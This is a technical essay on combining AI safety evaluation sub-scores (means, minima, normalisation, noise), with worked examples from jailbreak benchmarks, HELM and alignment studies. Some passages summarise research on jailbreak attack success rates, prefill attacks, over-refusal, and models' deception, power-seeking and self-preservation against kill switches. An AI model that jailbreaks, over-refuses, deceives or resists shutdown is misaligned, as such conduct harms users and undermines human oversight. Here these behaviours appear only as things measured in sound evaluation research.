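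Nine models went through three simulated work scenarios: dealing with a chemical spill, deciding whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and answering a question about a financial service's data policy. Scores on single scenarios ranged from 0.19 to 1.00, and the models' averages across the three ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Every model's lowest component was 0.36 or less.

A model with one low component can still get a high geometric mean. On the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Pareto viability of only 0.43. It insisted on giving the customer details even after the legal team had warned of errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its other components were close to 1, so it scored 0.81, the highest of the nine models on that scenario.

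Libert and colleagues also take the arithmetic mean of the three scenario scores, so a high score can offset a low one. This choice matters as much as the first. Qwen 3.6 Plus ranks second by average score (0.73) but sixth by lowest score (0.35), while GPT-5.4 ranks last by average (0.53) but fourth by lowest (0.41).

Another worry about the minimum is that it relies on a single measurement. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) want to catch models that reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by invalid reasoning. Their score has four components, which measure whether each step is valid, whether the reasoning supports the answer, whether repeated attempts agree on the answer, and whether the attempts that agree also reason alike. They reject the arithmetic mean because three components of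 0.90 and one of zero still average 0.68. They reject the minimum because one badly calibrated component could dominate the decision, so they use a weighted geometric mean.

They also derive the weighted geometric mean. If the score changes smoothly, and a 1% rise in a component raises the score by the same percentage whatever the component's level, then the weighted geometric mean is the only rule that gives 1 when all components are 1. The derivation is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption of a constant percentage effect, and an evaluator who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion.

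The argument about calibration holds for moderate errors. Suppose three components are 0.90 and a faulty verifier reports the fourth as 0.40 instead of 0.80. The minimum falls by 0.40, while the geometric mean (with equal weights) falls by only 0.14, from 0.87 to 0.73. Near zero, the geometric mean can fall further than the minimum. If the verifier reports 0.01 instead of 0.10, the minimum falls by 0.09 and the geometric mean by 0.23, from 0.52 to 0.29. So the geometric mean protects against a bad measurement only if the measurement is not too close to zero.

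Shukla and colleagues have published a design but no results. They plan to compare the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean, the minimum and a learned rule. Their step-validity component already combines the geometric mean of the step scores with the minimum, because one wrong step can ruin a derivation.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) computes the power mean of ten cognitive ability scores for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, instead of picking one exponent. Fourati argues that the minimum is too sparse to be practical, since it changes only when the weakest ability improves, and that the arithmetic mean hides complete failures. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% by the arithmetic mean and 7% by this measure, while GPT-5 (2025) scores 58% and 24%.

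These figures depend on how the measure handles zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 on storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, which gives 16%. Using one thousandth instead would about double the geometric mean. Fourati also simulates raising the memory score to 30%, which would add 3 points to the arithmetic mean and nearly 40 to the geometric mean.

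As support, Fourati notes that the new scores are close to these models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 reached on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of human-level ability and a percentage of puzzles solved are different quantities that can easily be close by chance.

### Weights are rates of exchange

Evaluators often set weights by how important they think each axis is, but in a weighted arithmetic mean the weights determine how much gain on one axis offsets a loss on another. If refusal has a weight of 0.4 and honesty 0.2, a gain of 0.02 on honesty offsets a loss of 0.01 on refusal, however high or low the two scores are. An evaluator may think refusal is twice as important as honesty and still find that trade-off unacceptable.

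The OECD calls this a theoretical inconsistency in how people use weights. Even equal weights set a rate of exchange. In the OECD's example, an index of countries' technological achievement, they imply that a 2% rise in electricity consumption makes up for a 2% loss of patents. In a geometric mean, the rate also depends on the sub-scores. For axes i and j it is (wᵢ/sᵢ) / (wⱼ/sⱼ), so a point gained on a low-scoring axis makes up for more points lost on a high-scoring one.

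If weights are meant to express importance, the OECD recommends methods that use only the order of the scores. In the simplest of these, one system beats another if it is ahead on axes that carry more than half of the total weight. This method is non-compensatory because the size of a lead makes no difference, but it is far from conjunctive. With equal weights, Models A and C both beat Model B, since each is ahead of it on three of the four axes. A's 0.30 on internal robustness counts as one lost comparison, just as 0.70 would. An evaluator worried about very low sub-scores should not use this method on its own.

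### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three normalised indicators, and since then it has been their geometric mean (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). UNDP made the change because the arithmetic mean treated the three as perfect substitutes.

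Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) that the index now valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person but shortened life expectancy by a year would raise the index. Income there was so close to the bottom of its scale that a tiny gain outweighed a large loss in another component. The result also depends on where the scale begins, but Ravallion found that the geometric mean caused most of the fall in the index's valuation of longevity.

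Francisco Rodriguez, defending UNDP, replied that such trade-offs were not relevant to the index. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodriguez also agreed that the old index was deficient for assuming constant trade-offs. Ravallion seems right, because if trade-offs were a reason to drop the arithmetic mean, they are also a fair test of its replacement.

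The same thing happens with safety scores. Model C has 0.30 on refusal and 0.93 on honesty. If its developer raised refusal to 0.40 and let honesty fall to 0.70, the geometric mean would barely change, while the minimum would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. The more weight a rule gives the lowest axis, the less it gives the others, and the minimum gives them none until one of them becomes the lowest.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use a geometric mean for the overall index but an arithmetic mean for the education score, which combines the schooling that adults have had with the schooling that children can expect. UNDP lets a high score on one fully offset a low score on the other because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school. Benin scores 0.213 for adults and 0.578 for children, which gives 0.396 for education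 and 0.515 overall. A geometric mean within education would have lowered the overall figure to about 0.495. Safety evaluators can likewise average several tests of the same property and use a stricter rule to combine different properties.

### Choosing a rule

Evaluators can choose a rule more easily if they start with the trade-offs they would accept between scores. For example, if the refusal score falls by 0.10, how far would the honesty score have to rise for the system to be just as acceptable as before? It helps to answer this for both a good system and a poor one. In the table below, honesty starts at 0.80 and both axes have the same weight.

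| Fall in refusal | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.80 to 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.13 | No gain is enough |
| From 0.50 to 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.20 | No possible gain is enough | No gain is enough |

The three averages are close together in the first row, so the first question barely separates them and the choice depends mostly on the second. The arithmetic mean suits an evaluator who would accept a rise in honesty from 0.80 to 0.90 in both cases. The geometric mean suits one who would insist on perfect honesty in the second case, and a power mean with an exponent of about 0.4 suits one who would settle for 0.95. If further questions at other levels give very different exponents, no single power mean fits the evaluator's answers.

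An evaluator may also accept trades between some pairs of axes but not others. For example, an evaluator who would trade refusal in one language for refusal in another, but would never trade either for honesty, can average the two refusal scores and then take the minimum of that average and the honesty score. An evaluator who would accept trades above 0.60 but none below it should set a pass mark of 0.60 on every axis and average the scores only of systems that pass on all of them.

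## Putting sub-scores on one scale

A minimum of 0.60 means little unless 0.60 is about equally good on every axis. An arithmetic mean is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If an evaluator stretches the scale of one axis, that axis counts for more in the mean, but a smaller weight restores the old ranking. The minimum has no weights to adjust and compares the sub-scores directly, so the choice of scales helps to determine which axis is lowest.

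Suppose an evaluator measures the refusal rates of two systems and estimates the cost of jailbreaking each one. To normalise the cost, the evaluator divides it by the amount that counts as a score of 1, which could reasonably be $15,000 or $50,000.

| | Refusal | Jailbreak cost | Cost ÷ $15,000 | Minimum | Cost ÷ $50,000 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 0.80 | $14,000 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
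| System Q | 0.90 | $13,000 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Dividing the cost axis by $15,000 makes refusal P's lowest axis, and Q ranks first by the minimum. Dividing it by $50,000 makes cost P's lowest axis, and P ranks first, although neither system has changed. Q leads by the geometric mean in both cases, because changing the divisor multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor.

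Separate pass marks avoid this problem if the evaluator converts each mark to the same scale as its sub-score. Suppose a system must refuse 85% of harmful requests and cost at least $10,000 to jailbreak. The cost mark is 0.67 on the first scale and 0.20 on the second. On both scales, Q passes and P fails because it refuses too few harmful requests. Any conversion that keeps the costs in the same order gives the same results. With a single pass mark of 0.75 on the minimum, both systems pass on the first scale and fail on the second.

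The OECD notes that indicators which already share a unit may need no normalisation, and that normalising them can lose information. However, equal scores in the same unit are not necessarily equally good. Refusal and honesty rates are both percentages, but refusing only 90% of requests for help with a bomb may be alarming, while 90% honesty under pressure may be better than any competitor achieves.

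Four methods of normalisation are common. In the table, x is a raw result for which higher is better.

| Method | Formula | What gets 0 | What gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (x − worst) / (best − worst) | The worst model tested | The best model tested |
| Fixed cap | x / cap, but at most 1 | A raw result of 0 | The cap or anything above it |
| Two reference models | (x − lower) / (upper − lower) | A match for the lower reference | A match for the upper reference |
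| Distance from a pass mark | x / mark | A raw result of 0 | A result exactly at the mark |

### Scaling across the models tested

Min-max scaling is popular because it needs no outside standard. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, uses it to combine scores from competitions with different metrics. In each competition, the best model gets 1.0 and the worst gets 0.0.

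Min-max scaling works badly with a composite that takes the minimum, because it gives the worst model on each sub-score a 0. Of the three invented models, A has the worst internal robustness, C the worst refusal rate, and B the worst honesty and resistance to adversarial prompts. All three therefore tie with a composite score of 0, even though B's raw sub-scores are all 0.70 or higher.

The OECD warns that min-max scaling stretches narrow ranges. If every model refuses between 97% and 99% of harmful requests, the one at 97% gets a 0. The schooling data in its handbook are a milder example. Adults in Slovenia averaged 7.1 years of schooling, the joint lowest of 23 countries, and those in the United States averaged 12, the highest. Slovenia gets 0 by min-max scaling but 0.59 as a share of the American figure.

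Outliers have the opposite effect. If most models score between 0.80 and 0.90 on an axis but one scores 0.10, a model at 0.80 gets 0.875. Without the outlier, it might get 0. The Environmental Sustainability Index, which compares countries, pulls in values beyond the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, but this would make little difference with a dozen models.

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, built a safety composite this way. Pal sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly worded and then inside published jailbreak templates, and scored them on four things:

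- the attack success rate with the templates
- the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
- the rise in the attack success rate when the templates were added (which correlates at 0.996 with the first)
- the gap between the attack success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons.

Pal scaled each sub-score so that the worst of the twelve models got 0 and the best got 100, then took the geometric mean. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 100 because it was the best on every axis, although the templates still worked on it 9.4% of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B was the worst on at least one axis, and that zero made its geometric mean 0, although it resisted 29% of the attacks.

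The scores also depend on which models are in the pool. Llama-3.2-1B scored about 20. If Pal had left out Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B would have been the worst model on the first three axes and scored 0, even though its replies would have been the same. A developer could also improve a model's score by having the evaluator add a worse model to the pool. Pal presents the composite as a description of each model's profile and says it is not a calibrated metric.

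Taking the minimum of Pal's sub-scores would put Phi-3.5-mini (about 72) ahead of Llama-3.1-70B (about 70), whereas the geometric mean puts Llama ahead, 84 to 78. Llama's lowest sub-score measures the gap between its attack success rates in different categories, which were 21.4% for cybercrime and 10.2% for weapons. Phi did worse in both categories, at 30.4% and 27.3%, but its rates are closer together, so it scores higher on this measure. The two-point lead is far too small to be reliable with about 80 prompts per category, but the example shows how easily a scale that looks sensible on its own can let a minor sub-score set the minimum.

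### Fixed caps

With a fixed cap, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are in the pool. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), which scores twelve models on finding security flaws in code, uses fixed caps for this reason. When lower values are better, it divides the value by the cap and subtracts the result from 1. With its cap of 120 seconds per task, a model that takes 60 seconds gets 0.5, and one that takes 120 seconds or more gets 0.

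But someone has to choose the cap. A cap of 240 seconds would raise the 60-second model from 0.5 to 0.75, which could make another axis its lowest. A cap also erases differences beyond it, so a model that takes two minutes gets the same 0 as one that takes an hour. Halder and colleagues combine their sub-scores by weighted averages, which limits the cap's effect. In their profile for heads of engineering, speed carries 7 of the 80 points of weight. Under a minimum, a 0 for speed would make the overall score 0, so caps that work well in an average may be much too harsh.

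The bottom of the scale matters too. One of their measures is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for a model that guesses whether code is vulnerable. They add 1 and halve the result, so guessing scores 0.5. On an axis that reports a rate, 0.45 might be a useful result, yet taking the minimum would rank it below guessing on the vulnerability measure.

The evaluator also has to choose the shape of the scale. A jailbreak cost of $14,000 scores 0.14 on a linear scale capped at $100,000, but 0.72 on a logarithmic scale with $100 as 0 and $100,000 as 1. The logarithmic scale is reasonable if raising the cost from $1,000 to $10,000 deters about as many attackers as raising it from $10,000 to $100,000. An evaluator who uses it should be ready to defend this assumption about attackers.

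### Scaling between two reference models

Another option is to measure each model against two others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this to compare versions of a model during development. The lower reference is a model the company wants to match or beat, and the upper reference is a stronger model that serves as the current target. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Reflection AI averages the scores within categories, including safety, and then across categories.

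The company replaced the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and it notes that composites are comparable only if they use the same references. Its confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty in the reference scores, which could matter a great deal when the references are close together. If the references score 0.90 and 0.92 on some axis, a model's score of 0.86 is rescaled to −2. If the upper reference had scored 0.94, the same model would get −1. Either way, this would probably be the model's lowest axis, even though 0.86 may be a respectable score.

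A model that is stronger overall may be less safe on some axis. If it supplies the upper reference, the formula gives safer models lower scores on that axis. With a lower reference of 0.90 and an upper one of 0.85, a model with 0.95 gets −1 and a model with 0.80 gets 2. An evaluator has to check each axis for this reversal. Negative scores also rule out the geometric and harmonic means, though not the minimum.

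*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), a paper on making a trained model forget particular data, uses more principled references. The lower reference is the model before forgetting, and the upper one is a model retrained without the data, which is the ideal result. A score of 0.5 means halfway to the ideal on any axis, so the scores are comparable at least in that sense.

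The formula can still give the same score to models that behave differently. It uses absolute differences, so it ignores whether a score rose or fell. If the original model scores 0.60 on a measure of memorisation and the retrained one scores 0.20, a model that drops to 0.40 and one that rises to 0.80 both get 0.5. Tang and Khanna also cap the scores at 1. On one benchmark, four of the eleven methods they compared got a perfect overall score for forgetting, although their exact-memorisation scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.19.

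For a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, they could not retrain a model, so they used the accuracy of random guessing, 0.25, as the upper reference. This is conservative, as they say, because a retrained model would probably do a little better than guessing. If accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.35, for example, the score would be 0.5 with a reference of 0.25 but 0.67 with a reference of 0.30.

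### Distance from a pass mark

Dividing each result by its own pass mark, as was done earlier for Model B, reliably shows whether a system passes. The resulting ratios are less reliable for ranking systems or finding the axis that most needs work.

If each sub-score is divided by its pass mark, the lowest axis can depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Suppose a system refuses 95% of harmful requests against a mark of 99%, and is honest 63% of the time against a mark of 70%. The ratios are 0.96 and 0.90, so honesty is the lowest axis. If the evaluator instead counts failures, the ratio is the allowed rate divided by the actual rate. The system complies with 5% of harmful requests when 1% is allowed, which gives 0.20, and lies 37% of the time when 30% is allowed, which gives 0.81. Refusal is now the lowest axis, although the system fails both marks under either count.

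For safety, the second count often seems better because failures cause the harm, and five times the permitted number of failures is far from acceptable. But it magnifies small differences between near-perfect results, which rest on very few failures.

Ratios also need a scale with a true zero. The OECD shows this with an example that divides two countries' temperature and humidity by the leading country's values, then averages the results. Between 2003 and 2004, one country's composite rises very slightly with temperatures in Celsius but falls very slightly with temperatures in Fahrenheit. Costs have a true zero, so converting them from dollars to euros leaves their ratios unchanged. Five-point ratings and the raw outputs of many probes have no true zero, and those probe outputs also share no unit with behavioural results.

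An evaluator who wants more than a pass/fail verdict can divide each axis into several levels. The OECD lists scales with levels such as "not achieved", "partly achieved" and "fully achieved". If the evaluator writes the criteria so that each level is about equally acceptable on every axis, the minimum is the lowest level across the axes. This loses the differences within a level. But matching levels are enough for taking the minimum, which depends only on the order of the sub-scores, whereas the arithmetic mean also depends on the distances between them.

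### Re-ranking the HELM leaderboards

Gilda and Gilda show how much the choice between mean and minimum can matter by applying both to two public leaderboards from HELM.

| | HELM Capabilities | HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 54 |
| Benchmarks | 5 | 10 |
| Rank correlation between mean and minimum | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 21 places |
| Models in both top fives | 4 | 0 |

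On HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fifth by its mean score but twelfth by its minimum, because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The result is more striking on *HELM Lite*, which Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced as a lightweight test of general capabilities and which includes question answering, mathematics, law, medicine and translation.

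The translation benchmark makes the HELM Lite result hard to interpret. Its metric is BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. A good translator often chooses different words from the reference, so even good systems score far below 1. Gilda and Gilda give a BLEU score of 0.26 as an example of the weak results that set the minimum. On the same leaderboard, the top models score 0.97 on one question-answering benchmark and 0.96 on school mathematics. HELM's figures all run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.26 that would be very poor in school mathematics may be a good result in BLEU.

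If translation is the lowest axis for most of the 54 models, then ranking by minimum is largely ranking by translation, and unsurprisingly the best translators are not the best models overall. Suppose one model has a BLEU score of 0.25 and its lowest other score is 0.60, while a second model has a BLEU score of 0.22 and its lowest other score is 0.80. The first model has the higher minimum, 0.25 to 0.22. If BLEU is rescaled so that 0.30 counts as 1, the translation scores become 0.83 and 0.73, and the second model has the higher minimum, 0.73 to 0.60.

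Gilda and Gilda don't list each model's lowest benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A simple check would be to rescale BLEU or drop it and see whether the top fives still have no models in common.

The result for HELM Capabilities is sounder, because a model can in principle solve every problem in Omni-MATH, so a score of 0.28 is a real weakness. The ranking also changes much less, with four of the top five models staying in the top five. But if one benchmark is the hardest for almost every model, it will set almost every model's minimum, and the other four benchmarks will hardly affect the ranking. The models on both leaderboards are old, so the comparison is useful evidence about aggregators but weak evidence about current systems.

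### Ceilings by type of evidence

So far the scales have concerned how well a system did. Gilda and Gilda also propose to limit a sub-score by how strong its evidence is. Each type of evidence has a ceiling, which no sample size can raise:

| Type of evidence | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| AI judges and crowd workers | 0.70 |
| Structured rubrics and automatic metrics | 0.85 |
| Controlled human evaluations | 0.95 |
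| Mathematical proofs | 1.00 |

When a composite score takes the minimum, the weakest type of evidence caps the total. AI judges mark four of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, so no model could score above 0.70 on it. Claude Opus 4.7 would fall from 0.94 to 0.70, while Grok 4.3 would stay at 0.63. The gap between them would shrink from 0.31 to 0.07, and a perfect model would tie with Opus. If the pass mark were 0.75, no model could pass, however safe it was.

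That might be the right outcome if AI judges are too unreliable to support a release decision. But a reader who sees 0.70 cannot tell whether the model failed 30% of the tests or passed nearly all of them but was scored by a weak judge. The first problem calls for a safer model and the second for a better judge.

Gilda and Gilda's evaluation software uses a multiplier instead, giving a score from a small sample 0.7 times the weight of a full evaluation. Applied to the sub-scores, a multiplier would at least keep good and mediocre results apart, since 0.99 would become 0.69 and 0.72 would become 0.50. But it would rescale only the weakly tested axis, which would then often have the lowest score.

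The ceilings did not change the HELM rankings by minimum. They lowered some high scores, such as the 0.97 for question answering, but the lowest benchmark scores were well below any ceiling. The re-ranking therefore does not test whether the ceiling figures are right.

Gilda and Gilda's argument for the 0.70 ceiling on AI judges is weak. They cite research by Anthropic which found that models' accounts of their own reasoning were faithful 25% to 39% of the time, and other work showing that AI judges prefer polished answers even when these contain factual errors. The first finding is about whether a model accurately reports how it reached an answer, and a judge that is bad at this can still be good at recognising a refusal. They give no calculation that derives 0.70 from either finding, and it is unclear why crowd workers should have the same ceiling. They describe the tiers as defaults that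 need "community calibration".

A better basis would be each judge's measured accuracy on a particular task. Pal had a person re-check about 80 replies per model and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. For the same AI judge, kappa ranged from 0.71 on replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.91 on those from Gemini-2.5-Pro. Samples of 80 are small, but there was a strong pattern of lower agreement for models that were easier to jailbreak. A single ceiling for all AI judges would be too strict for some of these models or too lenient for others.

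In training, Reflection AI used two automated graders to penalise unnecessary content and unhelpful evasion. It set the weight of each kind of flag based on its measured precision, the share of flags that human labels confirmed. This calibration requires human labelling, and the evaluator has to repeat it when the model or the task changes.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) separates two judgements that a ceiling by type combines. An assessor first states how much confidence a piece of evidence deserves, then how far the conclusion would hold if the evidence were sound, and how far if it were not. A ceiling of 1.00 for mathematical proofs would hide that a proof can deserve full confidence and still give little support to a safety claim, because the property it proves may have little to do with how the system causes harm.

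## Independent axes and measurement error

People who design composite scores often want the axes to be independent, but "independent" has at least four meanings here. Two axes can be independent in one sense and strongly dependent in another.

| Meaning | Example | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Different in concept | Refusal and honesty are different properties | Whether to average the two or take their minimum |
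| Uncorrelated across models | Models that refuse more are no more or less honest | Whether an average counts the same thing twice |
| Unrelated measurement errors | The two tests use different prompts and judges | How often a sound system passes both tests |
| Separate causes of failure | An attack that defeats one leaves the other intact | Whether one can serve as a backup for the other |

Taking the minimum is justified as long as the axes measure conceptually different properties and the system must have each one. If a failure of refusal and a failure of honesty are each enough to cause harm, a release decision depends on the worse of the two. This holds even if refusal and honesty go together in most models, or if one flaw in training would ruin both. But if an evaluator measures the same property twice, such as refusal with two similar sets of prompts, the average is a better estimate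 than the minimum, and the gap between the two results may be mostly chance.

Separate causes matter when someone multiplies probabilities or relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. Correlations across models are poor evidence about whether causes are separate, because refusal and honesty could be uncorrelated across a hundred models and the same harmful fine-tuning could still severely degrade both in any one of them.

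### Three factors or one

Two studies from 2026 examine how safety scores correlate across models, and they reach different conclusions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight benchmarks on up to 192 models. Item response theory comes from psychological testing, where it separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the chance that a model gives the safe response to a prompt is

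P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, so each model got eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations, on the 134 models with complete results. They settled on three factors.

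| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks mark replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity metric and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The three factors explain 77% of the variance in abilities, and a single factor explains 47%. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. The third factor is less certain because some statistical criteria favour two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

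The last column of the table shows that the three groups of benchmarks line up with three ways of marking replies, so some of the grouping may come from the judges rather than the models. Do-Not-Answer, for instance, is nominally a test of refusal, but it is grouped with TruthfulQA. Marking all the replies with one judge would show how much of the grouping remains.

Models that do well on some safety benchmarks tend to do badly on others. AHB, which tests refusal, has a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, has correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

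Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged scores from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, whose average pairwise correlation is −0.18. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that needless refusals raised the score, the average correlation rose to 0.78. A short test of 25 well-chosen prompts also predicted the full ranking better, and its rank correlation with the full composite rose from 0.79 to 0.96. With all eight benchmarks and 25 randomly chosen prompts, the same reversal raised that correlation from 0.65 to 0.82.

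The reversed composite is more coherent, but it is not a better safety score because it measures how readily a model refuses, whether or not the request is harmful. A model that refuses everything scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three benchmarks, which gives a mean of 0.67, a reversed mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. A more sensible model that scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 has a mean of 0.77, a reversed mean of 0.63 and a minimum of 0.70. When improving one desirable property tends to worsen another, the minimum favours models that balance the two. If an evaluator reports over-refusal separately, the minimum no longer penalises models that refuse too much.

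*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found much more agreement between axes than the previous study. It tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and protecting users' privacy. It used 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under growing pressure over several turns, and a Claude model scored each result from 1 to 5. The correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95.3% of cases and averaged 0.54, compared with an average of 0.10 across the eight benchmarks in the previous study, before any reversal.

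Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, called the first component, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second component explained only 7.8%. They conclude that there is a general alignment factor, comparable to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

Several differences in design could explain much of the disagreement:

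- **Over-refusal.** Petrova and Burden's top mark requires a reply to be both appropriate and helpful, so a model that refuses too much can lose points in any scenario. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measure over-refusal on a separate benchmark, where it shows up as a negative correlation.
- **Judges.** If a single judge likes or dislikes a model's style, all 37 scores move together. Petrova and Burden checked about 450 transcripts with judges from two other companies and found almost no bias towards Claude models, but all three judges could share other blind spots.
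- **Overlapping behaviours.** The 37 behaviours include both "deception" and "strategic deception", which correlate at 0.93. Near-duplicates like these increase the share of variance that one component can explain.
- **Choice of models.** With fewer models than behaviours, the estimated structure may be unstable. The general factor also correlates at 0.72 with an index of capabilities, and developers who invest in safety probably train for many of these behaviours at once.

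The treatment of over-refusal seems to be the most important of these, since it changes the sign of some correlations and not just their size.

A general factor would not make the minimum redundant, because correlated scores can rank the models without showing whether any of them is good enough. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first overall with 4.66 out of 5 but scored only 3.36 on prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations might test a few behaviours as proxies for the rest. That could work for estimating an average but is risky for a minimum, because the lowest score may be on an axis the evaluator left out.

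Petrova and Burden find one exception to the general factor, self-preservation, which has a slightly negative weight of −0.113. With 24 models, a weight that close to zero could easily be due to chance. If the negative sign is real, models that behave better elsewhere would do slightly worse on this axis, which is bad news because a high mark means that the model supports human control, such as keeping a kill switch. Petrova and Burden instead interpret the result as reduced self-preservation in the better models, which is hard to reconcile with their marking scheme.

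### Counting an axis twice

A mean counts a duplicated axis twice. This would happen if the evaluator of the three invented models added a fifth axis that exactly repeated one of the other four.

| | Mean of four | Refusal repeated | Internal robustness repeated | Minimum in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.682 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.70 |
| Model C | 0.785 | 0.688 | 0.820 | 0.30 |

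Repeating the refusal axis moves Model C from first place to last, while repeating the internal robustness axis leaves C first and puts Model A last. The minimum stays the same in both cases because repeating a score doesn't change which score is lowest.

Real benchmarks are rarely exact copies of each other, but some come close. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89, so an average that includes both gives extra weight to refusal. Two sub-scores in Pal's jailbreak composite correlate at 0.996 because one is calculated from the other. The first is the attack success rate with the templates, and the second is the rise they cause, which is that rate minus the rate without them. The rate with templates runs from 9% to 71%, while the rate without them is never above 17%, so the subtraction changes little.

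Pal acknowledges that the composite counts attack success twice. Without the duplicate, Mixtral-8x7B's geometric mean would rise from about 58 to about 62, because its poor resistance to attacks would count only once. Its minimum would rise less, from 47 to 49.

The minimum loses some of this advantage when the scores contain errors. If two measurements of the same property have unrelated and equally large errors, the lower one is on average 0.56 standard errors below the true value. Averaging them instead gives an unbiased estimate and cuts the standard error by 29%. An evaluator should therefore average repeated measurements of the same property before taking the minimum.

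### Noise lowers the minimum

The same bias affects axes that measure different properties. Suppose a system has the same true score on every axis, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard error. The mean of the sub-scores is unbiased, but the minimum is the sub-score with the lowest error, so it tends to fall below the true score. The expected minimum is about 1.03 standard errors below the true score with four axes, and about 1.54 below with ten.

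If the errors have a common correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the bias for four axes from 1.03 to 0.73. Shared errors make the minimum less biased, but they also make it more likely that all the sub-scores are wrong in the same direction.

The bias is largest when the true scores are equal and nearly disappears when one axis is far below the others. In Model A, no plausible error would lift internal robustness from 0.30 to above 0.90, so the measured minimum is about right on average. If Model B's figures are its true scores and the evaluator uses 100 prompts per axis, each standard error is about 0.045 and the expected minimum is about 0.67, below the true minimum of 0.70.

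Noise therefore penalises balanced systems, which the minimum is supposed to favour. For example, suppose one system truly scores 0.80 on all ten axes, and another truly scores 0.75 on one axis and 0.95 on the other nine. With 100 prompts per axis, the balanced system's minimum averages about 0.74 and the other's averages 0.75, so the system with the lower true minimum ranks slightly higher. With 400 prompts per axis, the standard errors halve and the balanced system's minimum averages about 0.77, so it correctly ranks first.

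More prompts do not remove errors that come from the judge. Agreement between Pal's judge and a human, for instance, correlates at −0.96 with the attack success rate. Pal shows how to correct a rate if the judge's own error rates are known:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (share of real successes detected − false-positive rate)

Pal assumes, for illustration, that the judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of other replies. Correcting for these errors lowers Qwen2.5-72B's success rate on plainly worded requests from 1.8% to 0.9% and raises Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate with templates from 70.8% to about 78%. The same judge can make one sub-score too low and another too high, so the correction may change which axis is lowest.

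### Passing every test

Noise also affects pass rates. If a safe system passes each test 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it passes all four of four tests 81% of the time and all ten of ten tests 60% of the time. If the errors always coincide, it passes every test 95% of the time. In the worst case, where no two errors coincide, the figures are 80% for four tests and 50% for ten.

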